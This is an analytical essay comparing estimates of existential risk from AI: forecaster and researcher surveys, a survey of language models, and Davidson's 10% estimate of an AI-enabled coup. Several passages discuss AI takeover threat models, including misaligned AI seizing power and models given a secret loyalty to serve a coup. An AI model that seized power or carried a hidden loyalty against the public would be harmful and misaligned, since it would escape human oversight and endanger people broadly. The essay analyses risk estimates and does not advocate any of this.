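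The 38% assumes that somebody develops transformative AI but the 25% does not, so the two cannot be compared directly. The newsletter Future Matters at first mixed them, and Eli Lifland, who had compiled the forecasts, corrected it in a comment. The forecasters gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100, so the chance of misaligned takeover given such AI is 25% divided by 0.81, or about 31%. That is roughly four fifths of the 38%, which leaves about a fifth of the risk for everything other than misaligned takeover.

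That fifth is a rough figure, since the two questions have different deadlines and define the technology differently. The forecasters' answers also ranged from 3% to 91.5% on takeover and from 4% to 98% on existential catastrophe. Five of them had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, before they joined the group. The same calculation with only those five forecasters' figures leaves almost three tenths of the risk for other catastrophes.

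It is unclear where the forecasters put deliberate misalignment. Most had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and if they used "misaligned" in his sense, an AI that seizes power as its designer intended belongs in the remaining fifth, along with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. If they meant any AI hostile to humanity, it belongs in the four fifths. So the fifth is neither an estimate of deliberate misalignment nor a reliable upper limit on it.

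A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for this wording, from 1,321 answers. The question does not exclude an AI built to exterminate people, but the answers do not show how much of the probability comes from such cases.

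Asking about causes separately helps, but the result depends on how one asks. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers divided probability among five scenarios and an "other" category, assuming that an AI catastrophe had happened. One scenario was intentional misuse by one or more actors. The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, so the typical researcher thought misuse about as likely as each of the other four. Misuse would presumably include an AI that somebody deliberately made dangerous, but also any ordinary model that people used to cause a catastrophe.

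Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%. Kauk also asked each model for the most likely main cause, from the four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Rogue AI made up 88% of the answers and malicious use about 0%, although the description of malicious use included deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents.

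The models may still have given malicious use some probability. If every model gave rogue AI a 50% chance of being the main cause and malicious use a 20% chance, all of them would choose rogue AI. Kauk also thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written. The answers may therefore neglect deliberate cases partly because the literature does.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments take no additional precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for centralisation of power, and about 17% for misalignment. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 27.5%.

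"Catastrophe" here can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures for different risks come from different groups of people. The categories overlap too. Another of the 24, dangerous capabilities, explicitly includes harm from malicious people and from misaligned systems. A secretly loyal model that seized power could fall under dangerous capabilities, misalignment or centralisation of power, so adding the figures would count it more than once.

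The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, uses a much higher threshold. The median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. Deaths caused by an AI built to kill people would count, but a coup that left nearly everyone alive would not.

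The institute asked separately about authoritarianism. If progress is rapid, the median expert estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That figure does not separate leaders who build loyal AI systems from leaders who use ordinary ones for surveillance and censorship.

The experts also considered what might cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, with deliberate human weaponisation of AI in a group below these. That ranking may not hold for larger disasters, because a single mistake can cause a small accident, but someone who wants to seize a country has a reason to aim for an enormous effect.

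Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States comes closer to deliberate misalignment. He gives the same figure for the next 30 years in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, and says the chance of a coup from existing political trends, without AI, would be around 2%.

Davidson describes three ways to carry out such a coup. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems loyal to him, somebody could give widely used systems a secret loyalty, or a small group could have exclusive access to very powerful AI. Giving systems a secret loyalty is deliberate misalignment, and so is building an openly loyal robot army if someone trained it to serve a ruler against the wishes of the public. A group with exclusive access might need only an ordinary model that follows instructions.

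Converting this 10% into a risk of existential catastrophe takes two more guesses: how much of the risk involves AI systems that somebody made disloyal to the public, and how many of those coups lead to permanent rule over the world. If the answers are half and one in ten, the result is 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's original 5%. If they are three quarters and one half, it is 3.75%, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. Neither result includes coups that begin in other countries or people who want AI to replace humanity.

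### Is deliberate human action the larger danger?

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that the main existential danger is people deliberately using power stupidly or selfishly, rather than accidents, which usually get more attention. It predicts that AI will improve gradually, so people will have very capable systems before anyone has a superhuman one, and some will use them for harm as soon as they can. For example, the developer of the image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but people soon made both with Stable Diffusion, a freely available rival.

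The author applies this to a figure from the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had suggested a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. He thinks the figure makes sense only if we assume that humanity survives the deliberate misuse of earlier systems. In a comment he puts the risk without that assumption well below 5%. Misuse alone would justify a reduction from 15% to below 5% only if humanity had less than a one in three chance of surviving it. But he also expects that work against misuse would make alignment easier, and that restrictions on AI research might delay the danger.

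A commenter replies that misuse can displace the later danger only if the misuse is itself an existential catastrophe, and doubts that systems short of superintelligence could cause one. This is a strong objection to the author's examples, because most of them, such as revenge attacks and manipulated elections, would leave humanity intact.

The author then imagines someone who tells every new AI system to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. This is much closer to deliberate misalignment, and he expects systems with these instructions to become dangerous before systems with innocent ones do. The commenter thinks the two dangers would arrive at almost the same time. If so, preventing the deliberate danger would add little time to solve the accidental one, but it could still greatly reduce the total risk.

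YonatanK (2025), in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, worries that a small group could use AI to kill everyone else. He complains that people now treat "AI risk" as nearly synonymous with the risk of misaligned AI destroying humanity. Mitchell Porter replies that powerful leaders may be ruthless but rarely want to exterminate humanity, and would be more likely to disarm their rivals. He also expects that anyone who came to rule the world through AI would soon lose control to it. Another commenter, Seth Herd, agrees that people neglect the danger and would call the outcome a real catastrophe, but thinks the survivors would probably rebuild civilisation.

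Most of these arguments concern obedient AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of people using aligned AI to fight a war that causes extinction. That risk belongs in the total, but it is neither U nor D because it comes from misuse of an obedient system. Someone who is sure that human malice is the larger danger can still believe that deliberate misalignment is a small part of it, since attackers may have no reason to train a disloyal model if an ordinary one will do what they ask.

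People who want to misuse AI have a reason to misalign it deliberately if companies build models that refuse, or if other people are watching. A president whose military AI follows the law cannot simply order it to stage a coup, and would have to replace or corrupt it. Better safeguards against misuse could therefore shift some of the risk to deliberate misalignment.

Deliberate action could also be the larger danger even if it isn't the more likely one. In a discussion of Forethought's work on coups, Davidson suggests that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

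### How the numbers get misread

The web page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% after extinction estimates of 20% from Paul Christiano and 19% from Katja Grace. It correctly describes Carlsmith's figure as the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. But a reader who reads all three as extinction estimates would conclude that Carlsmith is the most optimistic, when he may only have counted fewer routes to disaster. His figure also includes catastrophes that people survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction.

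Broad estimates can also be reported as estimates of a narrower risk. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* says the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The question that produced the 5% median did not mention loss of control, and it included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A researcher thinking of a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army could have given the same answer.

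*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly includes a 10–25% estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in a list of estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The paper notes that his figure includes intentional misuse, and quotes him in a footnote. He was referring to something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation, whether because of the model or because of people, organisations or countries. This is broader than the list's description because it also covers deliberate human action and disasters short of extinction.

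Even a correctly labeled estimate may mislead readers if they remember the number better than the label. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried that readers anchor on the lowest number in an author's range. The commenter also recalled that an early draft of Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent AI takeover was relatively unlikely.

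These mistakes get worse when people combine figures. Someone who read Amodei's 10–25% as the risk of losing control, and then added Davidson's 10% for a coup, would count some human wrongdoing twice. If they instead treated Carlsmith's figure as the risk from AI in general, they would add nothing for human wrongdoing and so leave it out.
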